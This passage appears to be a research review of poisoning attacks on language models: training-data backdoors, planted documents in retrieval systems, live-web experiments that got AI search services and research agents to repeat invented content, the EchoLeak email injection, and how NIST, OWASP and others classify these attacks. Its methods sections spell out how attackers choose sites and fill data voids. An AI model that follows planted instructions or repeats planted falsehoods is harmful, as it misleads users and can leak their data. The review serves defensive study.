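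The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts when 0.1 percent of the data was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate was only 10.5 percent. It fell to 1.4 percent in a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005 percent of the data. The 2025 study used a tenth as many documents and got a much stronger result. Since all models trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters for this behavior.

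Later training sometimes deactivates a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favor one answer over another, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, similar training had almost no effect on a backdoor planted earlier.

If the attacker wants to make the model worse in general, the share matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different shares of poison and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed

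Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Since ε is a share, adding clean text reduces this kind of damage. The near-constant number seems to belong to targeted backdoors, which affect a small set of inputs.

### Share of the collection and share of the context

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, covers the 250 training documents and PoisonedRAG's five texts in the same paragraph on data poisoning. Both are similar shares of all the data. The five texts are about 0.0002 percent of NQ's 2,681,468, and the 250 documents are 0.00016 percent of the largest training run. But in retrieval-augmented generation, the model reads only the texts that the retriever selects. The next table shows what the shares become if the retriever finds every planted text.

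| Planted texts | Texts in the collection | Share of the collection | Texts in the context | Share of the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,681,468 | 0.00004% | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 2,681,468 | 0.00007% | 10 | 20% |
| 5 | 2,681,468 | 0.0002% | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 21,015,324 | 0.00002% | 5 | 100% |

If the collection grows eightfold, the planted documents' share of it falls to an eighth of what it was, but the retrieved context stays the same. A company that calculates its risk from the size of its archive would therefore badly misjudge it. *FORGE* (2026), which tests attacks on agents that write research reports, similarly finds that the planted share of the retrieved documents matters more than the absolute number of planted documents. On the open web, where planted documents faced competing evidence, isolated ones had little effect, while several that supported one another had more.

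A planted text's share of the context only partly predicts whether the attack succeeds. One CorruptRAG text and one plain false text each take up a fifth of a five-text context, but their success rates differ widely. Success also depends on how many texts contradict the planted one and whether the planted one gives the model a reason to discount them.

Poisoning a RAG system resembles poisoning training data in that a few documents can produce a targeted effect even among a vast amount of unrelated data. Unlike the model in a RAG system, a model in training does read the unrelated data, but that data presumably almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the gibberish.

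The number of documents also matters differently in training and retrieval. In training, 100 documents failed where 250 worked, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text to learn the behavior. A planted document can change an answer the first time the retriever returns it. But 250 training documents can affect any prompt that contains the trigger, while 250 DenialRAG passages cover only 250 questions and their close variants. Phantom narrows this gap by tying one document to a trigger.

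In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, whatever the text was about. In retrieval, by contrast, adding thousands of unrelated documents to the collection does not weaken a planted document, but a few good documents on the same question can remove its effect at once by pushing it out of the top-k.

In the agent experiments, the backdoor with the file-path trigger worked better in larger models, succeeding on 13.1 percent of prompts in the smallest, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. But all five single-document RAG attacks that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested worked less well on average against the frontier models. InceptionRAG, which uses two documents, may be an exception. It succeeded on 46 percent of NQ questions with Llama 2 7B and 88 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, perhaps because the stronger model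 was better at combining the documents.

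## Three 2026 experiments on AI search and the open web

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers added their documents to the knowledge base or put them straight into the context. On the open web, an attacker has to publish a page and hope that a search engine indexes it and ranks it highly for queries that an AI system generates as it works. Three groups studied this in 2026. Two published invented material on the live web, and the third simulated small additions to existing pages.

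### Posts on sites that AI search already cites

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, began by examining which websites AI search services such as Perplexity cite in their answers. The group, at Fudan University in China, put 120 questions to each of ten services, six Chinese and four American, and collected 17,211 citations. The share of a service's citations that went to its 20 most-cited sites ranged from 20.5 percent at DeepSeek to 70.8 percent at Baidu's Wenxin.

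Many of these sites publish text from anyone with an account. The researchers tried to register and post on 22 platforms behind frequently cited sites, and 15 had low or moderate barriers to both. Reddit was one of the harder platforms to post on because it requires a record of earlier activity and its communities moderate posts strictly.

In the main experiment, in April 2026, the researchers wrote about three topics: an invented engineering method called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers. They published an article on each topic on nine platforms that the services tended to cite. Every article contained made-up names and figures as markers, so that the researchers could recognize its content in an answer.

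Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited an article about the protocol. Across all three topics, 17.5 percent of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5 percent contained a marker. The study also reports a citation rate of 62.9 percent for the protocol, but this counts each service's answers only from the day it first cited an article about the protocol. Over the whole week, the rate was probably a little under 40 percent.

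Results varied widely when Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three posts about each of ten more inventions, including a snack shop, a toy and a theme park. Overall, 32.4 percent of 2,100 answers cited a post, though DeepSeek cited none. Eight services cited the posts about a photography project, which appeared in 58 percent of answers, but only three cited those about a smart door latch. No service cited the posts about a scented storage box, apparently because the services misread its name.

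The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. The researchers wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure travel destinations and put one of each pair on a site that the services frequently cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. The article on the frequently cited site always appeared in answers first. On the other sites, it took at least 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citation within a week.

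The researchers removed all the articles on the first three topics after 11 days, but ByteDance's Doubao still cited the protocol on each of the next four days, probably from stored copies. The operator of a private knowledge base can delete a planted document and its vector together, but a web publisher can delete only the page, because someone else controls the index.

### Filling a data void

An attacker can also target a data void, a search term for which little or no reliable content exists. Researchers first described data voids in conventional search engines. There, a user can see that the results are a strange mix of blogs and obscure forums, but an AI answer hides most of these warning signs.

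Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, built 56 data voids and filled each with a single page. The group, at New York University Abu Dhabi, used five known strategies:

- attaching a false claim to a recent event
- coining a term
- reviving an old term with a new meaning
- renaming a familiar concept
- making up a conspiracy theory

One page, for instance, explained why small aircraft are always red and tied the claim to the 2026 Singapore Airshow. In the matching question, a supposed visitor asked why so many small aircraft there were red.

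Twenty-five days after publication, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 31 percent counted as successes for the attacker. Nearly all of the successes repeated content from the page and linked to it, while a few repeated it without a link or only listed the page as a source.

Success depended heavily on where the page was. The table shows the percentage of successful answers.

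| Location of the page | Pages | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site more than six years old | 20 | 38 | 78 | 52 | 56 |
| New site, submitted to Google | 21 | 43 | 14 | 30 | 29 |
| New site, not submitted | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups of new sites used GitHub's hosting service. The main difference was that the researchers submitted one group to Google by hand and left search engines to find the other. This simple step seems to explain why the first group reached 29 percent and the second zero, though the comparison is imperfect because the pages in each group covered different subjects. Guerra and colleagues describe visibility as costly, which is true of old domains but may not apply to new sites like these.

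How the pages were written hardly mattered, which weakens the case for buying generative engine optimization (GEO) services. GEO is the practice of writing or placing web content so that AI answer systems retrieve, cite or repeat it. In a preliminary analysis of ordinary web pages, the researchers had found that precise technical terms and statistics were each associated with about twice the odds of retrieval by ChatGPT. They built these and three other features into 46 of their pages and left them out of the other 10. The two groups' success rates did not differ significantly, and a further test ruled out a doubling of the odds. This is presumably because a page that is the only one on its subject has few competitors to outrank.

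Asking a skeptical question gave little protection. The success rate was 28 percent for skeptical questions, 31 percent for neutral ones and 34 percent for excited ones, and these differences could be due to chance. Skeptical questions did lead to more warnings. Among answers that used the planted content, 41 percent included some doubt about it after a skeptical question, compared with 16 percent after a neutral one. The 31 percent success rate includes these hedged answers and answers that only listed the page. About 22 percent of all answers passed on invented content with no warning.

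### Additions to pages that research agents keep returning to

A deep-research agent breaks a question into many searches and writes a long report from the results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that searches on the same subject often return the same few pages, some of which anyone can add to. Running many searches therefore may not dilute the influence of a single page.

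The Cornell Tech researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and canceling a Comcast subscription, through three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink). Sites with user-generated content, especially Reddit but also YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17 to 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved. Each agent had at least 10 topics on which it retrieved the same user-generated page for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

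Zhang and colleagues left the live pages unchanged to avoid misleading real users. Instead, a program placed between the agent and the search engine added a short recommendation for an invented product or business whenever the search engine itself returned a target page. In the main test, the program added about 13 words to the search snippet, the summary of roughly 25 words that search engines show under a link. In a second test, it added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. The results, in percent, were as follows.

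| Measure | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One page, snippet only** | | | |
| Altered page retrieved | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
| Report cites the page | 60.6 | 55.2 | 34.4 |
| Report names the invention | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
| Report names it, when the page was retrieved | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |
| **Three pages, full threads** | | | |
| Altered page retrieved | 35.7 | 75.6 | 61.7 |
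| Report names the invention | 18.8 | 30.7 | 18.3 |
| Report names it, when a page was retrieved | 52.5 | 40.6 | 29.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, 38 to 51 percent of reports cite the attacker's content. In the paper's tables, this range is the share of reports that mention the invention by name, counting only runs in which the agent received the altered page. Across all runs, the share is 22 to 37 percent. The abstract's second range, 30 to 53 percent, is also a conditional mention rate. It comes from the test with three full threads, although the abstract attributes it to poisoning an entire subreddit. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review from Peking University, repeats the first range as a citation rate. The actual citation rates are 34 to 61 percent, but they are less informative because a report may cite an altered Reddit thread for what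 its real users wrote.

Several choices probably made the attack look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers picked their target pages from the agents' searches, while a real attacker would have to guess them from ordinary search results. In the snippet test, the researchers assumed that the search engine would choose the added words for its summary. Neither test measured how long a comment would survive moderation. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and newer models are often harder to mislead with planted text. But the full-thread test probably made the attack look harder, because it placed the added text at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

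The group could not attack commercial products in this way, but it examined their citations on the same 176 questions. User-generated pages made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 percent (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. Attackers may therefore have almost no way to influence the OpenAI product through user-generated pages, unless it also draws on pages that it does not cite.

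Luo and colleagues used a stricter measure, whether the attacker's product became the report's top recommendation, and got much weaker results in 3,520 simulated research runs. Getting a product ranked first is evidently much harder than getting it mentioned. Pages with GEO features or injected instructions almost never put the product first. When a page introduced a fictitious criterion for comparing products, the agent searched and judged by that criterion, and the attack succeeded in 16 to 28 percent of reports.

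### Which condition is harder to meet

PoisonedRAG's texts were easy to retrieve because the attacker knew each question word for word. Publishers on the open web don't know the user's wording or the searches an agent will derive from it. The 40 WordPress posts and the 15 unsubmitted pages never reached a model, so their persuasiveness made no difference.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck for their attack too, but their main results only partly support this. Co-STORM missed the altered page in 39 percent of runs, and in another 30 percent it received the page but left out the invention. With STORM, more attacks failed after retrieval (39 percent) than at retrieval (24 percent). But the researchers had chosen pages that the agent was known to retrieve. They also tried 460 more varied questions about medical supplements, adapted from Reddit posts. Retrieval was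 clearly the larger obstacle in this test, where Co-STORM received altered content in 21.5 percent of runs. It named a nonexistent compound in 46.5 percent of those, or 10 percent of all runs.

For an arbitrary page, getting retrieved is harder than getting the model to accept its claims. Attackers can make retrieval easier by targeting a data void, where there is little competition, or by using a frequently cited page that already ranks highly, such as a popular Reddit thread. Once the page is retrieved, the answer still depends on whether the model accepts its claims. The invented product appeared in 45 to 100 percent of exposed reports when it was an alternative to a roadside assistance club, but in 0 to 30 percent when it was a cryptocurrency. In the Fudan experiment, services that had begun to cite the keyboard articles did so in 31 of 85 answers, but only 4 answers repeated a marker.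 The markers may undercount the articles' influence, because an article can affect an answer that doesn't repeat its odder statistics.

### Well-covered questions

The highest success rates in the two live experiments come from subjects the researchers invented. Inventing a subject lets the researchers trace an answer to a particular post and limits the harm to the public. It also helps the attacker, because a made-up name matches few other pages, no retrieved source contradicts the claim, and the model has no training data on the subject. In the PoisonedRAG tests, even a few correct texts on the same question could make a planted one much less effective.

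The debate about junior programmers gives some idea of what happens when other sources exist. Three of the ten services cited an article on it, compared with eight for the protocol. Over the week, the articles appeared in roughly 5 percent of answers and their markers in about 1 percent. Liu and colleagues point out that the topics also differed in other ways, so competition alone may not explain the gap. Guerra's group did not systematically compare well-covered subjects, which would have required planting falsehoods about them.

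Nobody would ask about an invented term such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones" without having heard it somewhere, so the attacker must first spread it through forums, social media or personal contact. The 31 percent applies only to people who ask the attacker's question, and the experiment provides no estimate of how many would.

The Cornell test is closer to ordinary use, since people do ask for restaurants in Austin or good antivirus software, and both subjects have plenty of real sources. But recommendations are unusually easy to manipulate. The attacker only needs the agent to add an invented restaurant to a list, and nothing in the other sources shows that the restaurant doesn't exist. If a question has one correct answer, such as what time a museum's car park closes, the model has to choose between the planted text and the sources that contradict it. The experiments don't show how often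 someone could change that kind of answer on the live web.

### Defenses tested on research agents

The simplest defense Zhang and colleagues tested against their attack was to block eight sites with user-generated content. This completely stops attacks that rely on additions to those sites, but it removes what real customers and patients wrote about their experience. With Co-STORM, the number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2 because the agent did not search for replacements. The average quality score, which another language model assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26, and a measure of the variety of sources fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

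That is a very small loss, though the abstract describes blocking as degrading the reports. The researchers argue that their measures are not sensitive enough, because the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and the variety measure may miss what is distinctive about first-hand accounts. They may be right, but then the size of the real loss is unknown. The loss probably depends on the question. A report on how to cancel a subscription seems likely to lose more than one on a subject that official sources cover well.

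Filters for unnatural text failed. The researchers compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones, using three detectors that measure how predictable the wording is. The detectors scored 0.62 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planted snippets were more fluent than what people write on Reddit, the reverse of what these filters rely on, so a filter that removes odd-looking text would remove genuine posts first.

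Comparing finished reports didn't help either. A manipulated report was more similar to a clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to one another. This is a weak test because we would expect two answers to the same question to be alike. The similarity between two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. In any case, a defender wouldn't normally have a clean report for comparison.

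A language model could also check each snippet for signs of manipulation. The researchers calculated that checking only user-generated pages would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls, and checking everything would add 33 to 61 percent. They did not measure how many planted snippets such a check would catch, so their results don't rule out this defense. Luo and colleagues found that labeling information with its origin preserved the quality of reports in their simulation, but an attacker could get around the labels by spreading the bait over several sites.

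### Fake support lines and paid answers

In September 2026, Israeli researchers described Dark Sourcery, a campaign in which criminals planted fake contact details for AI systems to repeat. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search sent people to fake call centers for airlines, travel platforms and banks, including one that posed as Lufthansa's, and that the technology companies denied liability. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026), the scammers used GEO methods to make models prefer their sources and present them as reliable. The security company Aurascape had earlier found scammers' phone numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, Gizmodo reported. Scammers had planted such numbers in ordinary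 Google results for years.

A data void can be as narrow as a single question, even about a well-known airline or bank. If a company doesn't publish a telephone number for a certain problem, a page that offers one may have no direct competitor. The user also has little reason to doubt the answer and may act on it immediately. This would fit the experiments, but it is uncertain whether it explains the success of Dark Sourcery.

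After an early version of the Cornell paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements acknowledged that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through posts there, and they changed their moderation practices. This prompted the additional test with 460 supplement questions.

An exposé in China in March 2026 drew attention to a commercial market in AI answers. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 GEO providers, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-speaking one, with advertised entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Most offered to monitor AI answers and to write or rewrite content for clients, and some offered to place the content on several platforms. Much of this is ordinary marketing, and the providers' claims about their results are unverified.

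The researchers then paid $14 for a service, posing as scientists who wanted more attention for a publication about PedoSAT, a nonexistent microscopy technique. The vendor received payment at 18:16 and had put 13 posts on five Chinese platforms by 18:44. The accounts it used had previously posted about unrelated businesses. At 19:44, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. A single purchase on an invented subject shows that the service can work but doesn't establish a success rate.

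Liu's group reported its findings to the operators of all ten AI search services. The operators of Doubao, Qwen, Kimi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI acknowledged the report and indicated that they would consider its recommendations in future development. The recommendations included drawing on a wider range of sites and watching for groups of new posts that appear at the same time, but the researchers had not tested either measure.

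## NIST's taxonomy and the dispute over poisoning or evasion

Official security guides usually list defenses by type of attack, but they differ in how they classify a document planted in a knowledge base. Depending on the guide, it is grouped with poisoned training data, adversarial inputs or injected instructions, or given its own category.

### What the attacker controls

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive AI, such as spam filters and image classifiers, separately from generative AI, such as chatbots. For each attack on generative AI, they identify something the attacker must be able to control.

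| What the attacker controls | Example | Attacks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text inserted into the data a model learns from | Data poisoning |
| The model | Weights changed through a public fine-tuning service | Model poisoning, removal of safety training |
| Resources | Documents and web pages the model reads at runtime | Indirect prompt injection |
| Queries | Questions the attacker submits | Direct prompt injection, extraction of prompts or models |

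A planted document is a clear case of resource control, and the glossary gives RAG as the main setting for it. The glossary also limits all poisoning attacks to the training stage, so under its definition, adding a document to a finished model's knowledge base does not count as poisoning.

Yet Vassilev and colleagues do use the term "knowledge base poisoning" in the taxonomy, for one of five techniques by which indirect prompt injection can corrupt a system's output. Their two examples are PoisonedRAG and Phantom. The other four techniques all involve instructions. For instance, an attacker can hide commands in an invisible part of a page, or send an email that tells an assistant to forward it to everyone in the user's address book.

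NIST gives evasion its own entry only in the predictive half of the taxonomy, where it is the main way to make a deployed classifier give wrong results. In the generative half, prompt attacks take its place for chatbots. For a RAG system, NIST must therefore choose between poisoning and prompt injection, and it classifies planted documents as prompt injection.

### Planted facts and planted instructions

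In 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. An outsider could email an employee instructions meant for the assistant. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer the employee's question, the instructions could make it pass internal data to the attacker. One way a model can leak data is by requesting a web address on the attacker's server that contains the data. Vassilev and colleagues had described attacks of this kind a few months before the disclosure. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

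NIST compares indirect prompt injection to SQL injection because it relies on a model receiving data and instructions in one stream. In SQL injection, a much older attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing commands and data to the database separately.

If a language model could separate instructions from data as reliably as a database with perfect protection against SQL injection, EchoLeak would fail because the model would read the email without following its instructions. The false museum review would still work because the model would use it as data. Such a database would also store a wrong closing time if somebody entered one.

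Zou and colleagues also treat prompt injection as a different attack from PoisonedRAG, whose texts contain no instructions. NIST's explanation of indirect injection therefore doesn't fit PoisonedRAG, which NIST gives as an example of it.

The formal definition fits false passages better. The 2025 glossary defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The input need not contain a command, and a false passage depends on that joining. Classifying false passages as prompt injection is therefore consistent with the definition, but the name and most of the recommended defenses suit only attacks that contain instructions.

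The line between facts and instructions isn't sharp either. "Ignore the museum's old notice" is an instruction, while "the museum's notice is out of date" is a statement, but both could lead a model to the same answer. CorruptRAG relies on statements like the second. A planted fact can also cause an action. If an agent pays invoices, a document with a false account number could redirect a payment without containing any instructions.

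A more useful test may be whether the text changes the model's task or only the information it uses. The EchoLeak email gives Copilot a second task that the employee never asked for. After reading the false review, the museum's chatbot still does the task the visitor gave it, but with bad information. In the 2023 edition of the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues similarly distinguished attacks that manipulate a model's primary task from the more common ones that add a malicious side task.

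### What changed between the editions

NIST's 2023 edition, published in January 2024, already included resource control in nearly the same words as the 2025 edition, but it had no entry for knowledge base poisoning. Its glossary described indirect prompt injection as an attempt to inject instructions through text the system takes in from a page or document. The 2025 glossary dropped the reference to instructions and defined the attack by resource control alone. This broader definition can cover PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues posted in February 2024.

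However, Vassilev and colleagues had already discussed some false content without commands in the taxonomy's 2023 edition. They mentioned that Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard had repeated each other's misinformation, and they listed the spread of disinformation from untrustworthy news sources among the possible attacks. They also warned that a second language model used as a moderator might fail to detect disinformation. That warning applies directly to knowledge base poisoning, but the 2025 edition omits it from the discussion of defenses against indirect injection.

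NIST's publication record for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists a corrected file from April 2025 and a June 2025 notice of an error on the first page of the index of attacks. It mentions possible changes in a future update but lists no newer edition.

### OWASP, MITRE, the BSI and the EU

The nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. Its definition of poisoning has widened. *LLM03*, from the first generation of the list, was titled "Training Data Poisoning" and discussed embeddings only as a step in training. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defined poisoning as the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data. Since a RAG system also turns its documents into embeddings, one could read this definition as covering a knowledge base.

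OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August 2026. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by the security training company HackerDNA, states that poisoning can now also occur during retrieval augmentation. That would include planted documents, which NIST's glossary excludes. But the summary also describes poisoning as harmful behavior "baked in rather than injected at runtime", and says that it can't simply be patched and that the remedy is to revalidate the data, or to retrain or replace the model. A planted document acts only at runtime and can be deleted without changing the model.

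Three other entries could cover the false museum review. Prompt injection, ranked first, includes any input that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer didn't intend, and HackerDNA's examples include a poisoned wiki page. Misinformation, ranked seventh, covers wrong but credible answers. The ninth-ranked entry, vector and embedding weaknesses, covers attacks on similarity search, many of which work even when the retrieved text contains nothing malicious. The review exploits the retriever's scoring to produce a credible wrong answer, so a reasonable person could file it under any of the four.

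This overlap could affect OWASP's ranking, which is based three-quarters on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on public incident records. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis, reports that 6,639 of the 7,714 recorded incidents had enough detail to classify. On the incident records alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, and misinformation would have ranked near the top. OWASP attributes the drop to organizations' efforts to block prompt injection, which leave fewer successful attacks to record. Classification might also contribute, because an investigator who sees only the wrong answer, and not the planted page that caused it, will probably record the incident as misinformation.

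The 2026 edition includes an appendix mapping its ten risks to nine other frameworks. Two of these come from NIST, but neither is its taxonomy of attacks, so readers have to work out for themselves how the two meanings of "poisoning" relate.

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS lists RAG poisoning separately from poisoned training data. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, treats indirect prompt injection as a form of evasion. The BSI and NIST would therefore both class EchoLeak as an attack on a model in operation, but they would place it in different families.

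The EU's AI Act, unlike these guides, has legal force. Article 15(5) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against several kinds of attack. It describes data poisoning as an attempt to manipulate the training data set, and adversarial examples or model evasion as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. On a plain reading, an attacker's document in a knowledge base isn't part of the training data set, but once retrieved, it is an input designed to cause a mistake. The article also mentions confidentiality attacks, which would cover EchoLeak. The label may matter less here than in the technical guides, because the duty applies to both poisoning and evasion.

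### The case for calling it poisoning

The attacker writes to a store in advance, and the document then affects every user whose question retrieves it until somebody removes it. This persistence doesn't distinguish the attack from evasion, since an altered stop sign persists too. A better argument for calling it poisoning is that the user's question is unaltered. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input the model has to judge, such as the sign. Here the attacker has left the museum visitor's question alone and tampered with the reference material. As in data poisoning, a clean input gets a wrong answer because of something that entered the system earlier.

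NIST's glossary offers some support for classifying false retrieved documents as poisoning. It describes RAG as a way to modify a model's internal knowledge without retraining. If adding documents modifies that knowledge, adding false ones ought to count as corrupting it.

The two attacks can also use the same web page. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a training dataset may be only a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. If a search engine also indexes those pages, a single false page might reach one model through training and another through retrieval. It would seem odd to call the page poison only in the first case.

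This reading makes it hard to say what doesn't count as poisoning. If poisoning means corrupting anything a system stores for later use, then a wrong address in a customer database becomes data poisoning as soon as a chatbot can look it up. NIST at least gives the term a clear boundary by limiting it to the training stage. This limit also separates problems that differ in practice, since deleting a review is far easier than retraining a model.

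### The case for calling it evasion

A planted document does not change the model's weights, and its influence ends when it leaves the context. Vassilev and colleagues draw a major division between attacks on training and attacks on a model in use, and a planted document clearly belongs to the second group.

A model's input is everything in its context, not just the user's question, so someone who has written one of five retrieved texts controls part of that input. The definition of an adversarial example has also broadened. The 2023 glossary described it as a modified test sample that causes a misclassification, and the 2025 glossary widened this to "misclassification or misbehavior", which can cover a chatbot's wrong answer.

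The retriever adds to the case for evasion because it is also a trained model, one that ranks texts by relevance. A text that an attacker has worded to rank higher than it should is an adversarial example in the ordinary sense. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG adjusts its texts with HotFlip, which Vassilev and colleagues note was originally designed to create adversarial examples for text classifiers.

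Two of the experimental findings also fit this reading. Unrelated texts in the collection barely weakened PoisonedRAG, and models abandoned false facts from a prompt more easily than those from training.

But a typical adversarial example fools a model and not a person. People can still recognize what a slightly altered image shows, which is how we know the model has made a mistake. A person who read the false museum review would believe it too, and the chatbot that repeats it is answering from the documents, as its developers intended. It's hard to call this evasion when the model hasn't missed a correct reading of the input. The objection is weaker for the white-box texts in PoisonedRAG, whose jumbled openings would put off a human reader but make the texts more likely to be retrieved.

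### The case for a separate class

Poisoning training data requires access to what the model learns from, and a classic evasion attack requires altering the sample that the model will judge. An attacker who plants a document can only write to a place that the system may consult later, which is why NIST needed the term "resource control".

The attack also depends on retrieval, a step the other two don't have. A poisoned example is read during training regardless of later queries, and an adversarial image goes straight to the classifier, but a planted document must first rank in the top-k among all the texts in the collection. As the live-web experiments showed, a page can fail completely at this step no matter how persuasive it is.

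Some guides already treat the data that a system consults at runtime as something to protect in its own right. MITRE's separate entries are one example. Another is *3. Development-time threats*, a page in OWASP's AI Exchange guide. It discusses tampering with the libraries of plans that AI agents draw on and assigns the stores that agents use at runtime to a separate control, "augmentation data integrity".

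A separate class defined by the attacker's capability would include both the museum review and the EchoLeak email, because both attackers wrote something that a model would read later. NIST already groups them on this basis as indirect prompt injection. Giving the group a new name wouldn't help a defender decide whether to look for commands or false claims.

Much of the dispute seems to come from using one label for two properties that a defender needs to know, how the text reaches the model and how it affects the model once read. "Resource control" describes the first, and NIST's scheme seems right about it. The scheme is too coarse about the second because it doesn't separate planted facts from planted instructions.

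### Three documents under each reading

The table illustrates the differences with the false museum review, a Phantom document that takes effect when a question mentions LeBron James, and the EchoLeak email. NIST's taxonomy would put all three under indirect prompt injection.

| Document | As poisoning | As evasion | As a separate class |
|---|---|---|---|
| False museum review | Targeted poisoning of one fact | Weak fit, since it would mislead a person too | Resource control, planted fact |
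| Phantom document | Backdoor or targeted poisoning | Input optimized against the retriever and the model | Resource control, planted instruction with a trigger |
| EchoLeak email | Weak fit, since it corrupts no knowledge | Input that makes a deployed model misbehave | Resource control, planted instruction |

The review best supports classifying the attack as poisoning, because it changes the answer to one question and its close variants, as targeted poisoning does in a trained model.

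Phantom is harder to classify. Chaudhari and colleagues call it a backdoor, but NIST associates backdoors with control over both the training data and the later input, and Phantom's attacker needs neither. Ordinary users supply the trigger when they ask about a basketball player. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues use "targeted poisoning" for attacks that spoil the answers to queries containing a certain word. That may be the closer match among attacks on training data, though Phantom works through a command that the model reads at runtime.

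The EchoLeak email fits the poisoning reading worst. Like the review, it is kept in a store, but it can leak private data without making any of the assistant's answers less accurate. Under NIST's categories of harm, that leak is a privacy compromise, while the review causes an integrity violation, meaning that the system produces output to suit the attacker.

### Which defenses each reading puts first

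A defender who treats planted documents as poisoning will start by checking the document store. For training data, Vassilev and colleagues recommend filtering the data and checking downloads against published hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. In a knowledge base, a hash could reveal tampering with a copied wiki page, but it couldn't expose the museum review, which is exactly what its author wrote. A record of who supplied each text would help more, since the museum could then exclude visitors' reviews when answering questions about closing times.

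Filtering might be easier for retrieval than for training. Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned samples in a large training corpus may be very difficult, but a RAG system can check just the handful of texts it retrieves for each question. Classifying the attack as poisoning also suggests adapting training methods with certified robustness, a proof that a limited number of corrupted examples can't change the result. Vassilev and colleagues call the results of research on these methods encouraging but say it needs to cover more complex models and more kinds of data.

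Under the evasion reading, the defender would work on the model instead. One method is adversarial training, in which developers generate misleading inputs and train the model to answer them correctly. Another is randomized smoothing, which tests a classifier's predictions on noisy versions of an input. SmoothLLM applies the same idea to language models by combining the answers to several randomly altered copies of a prompt, which requires running the model several times. These methods tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. In a RAG system, adversarial training could also make the model reject correct documents.

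Treating the attack as evasion also gives a reason not to rely on filtering as an easy defense. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to building a classifier that withstands them, which is hard. The result concerns classifiers, so it may not apply to documents.

If planted documents are a separate class, the natural place for a defense is between the document store and the model. The system could weigh each retrieved text by its source, compare texts that disagree, and record which texts went into each answer so that staff can trace an error and delete its cause. This defense would address both the store and the input, and few of its parts would be new.

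Under NIST's actual classification, a defender would instead start by looking for instructions. For indirect prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues list methods that filter commands out of third-party text, mark which text is untrusted, or train models to give some sources more authority than others. Because none of these offers full protection, they also suggest designing the system on the assumption that an injection may succeed, for example by using several models with different permissions.

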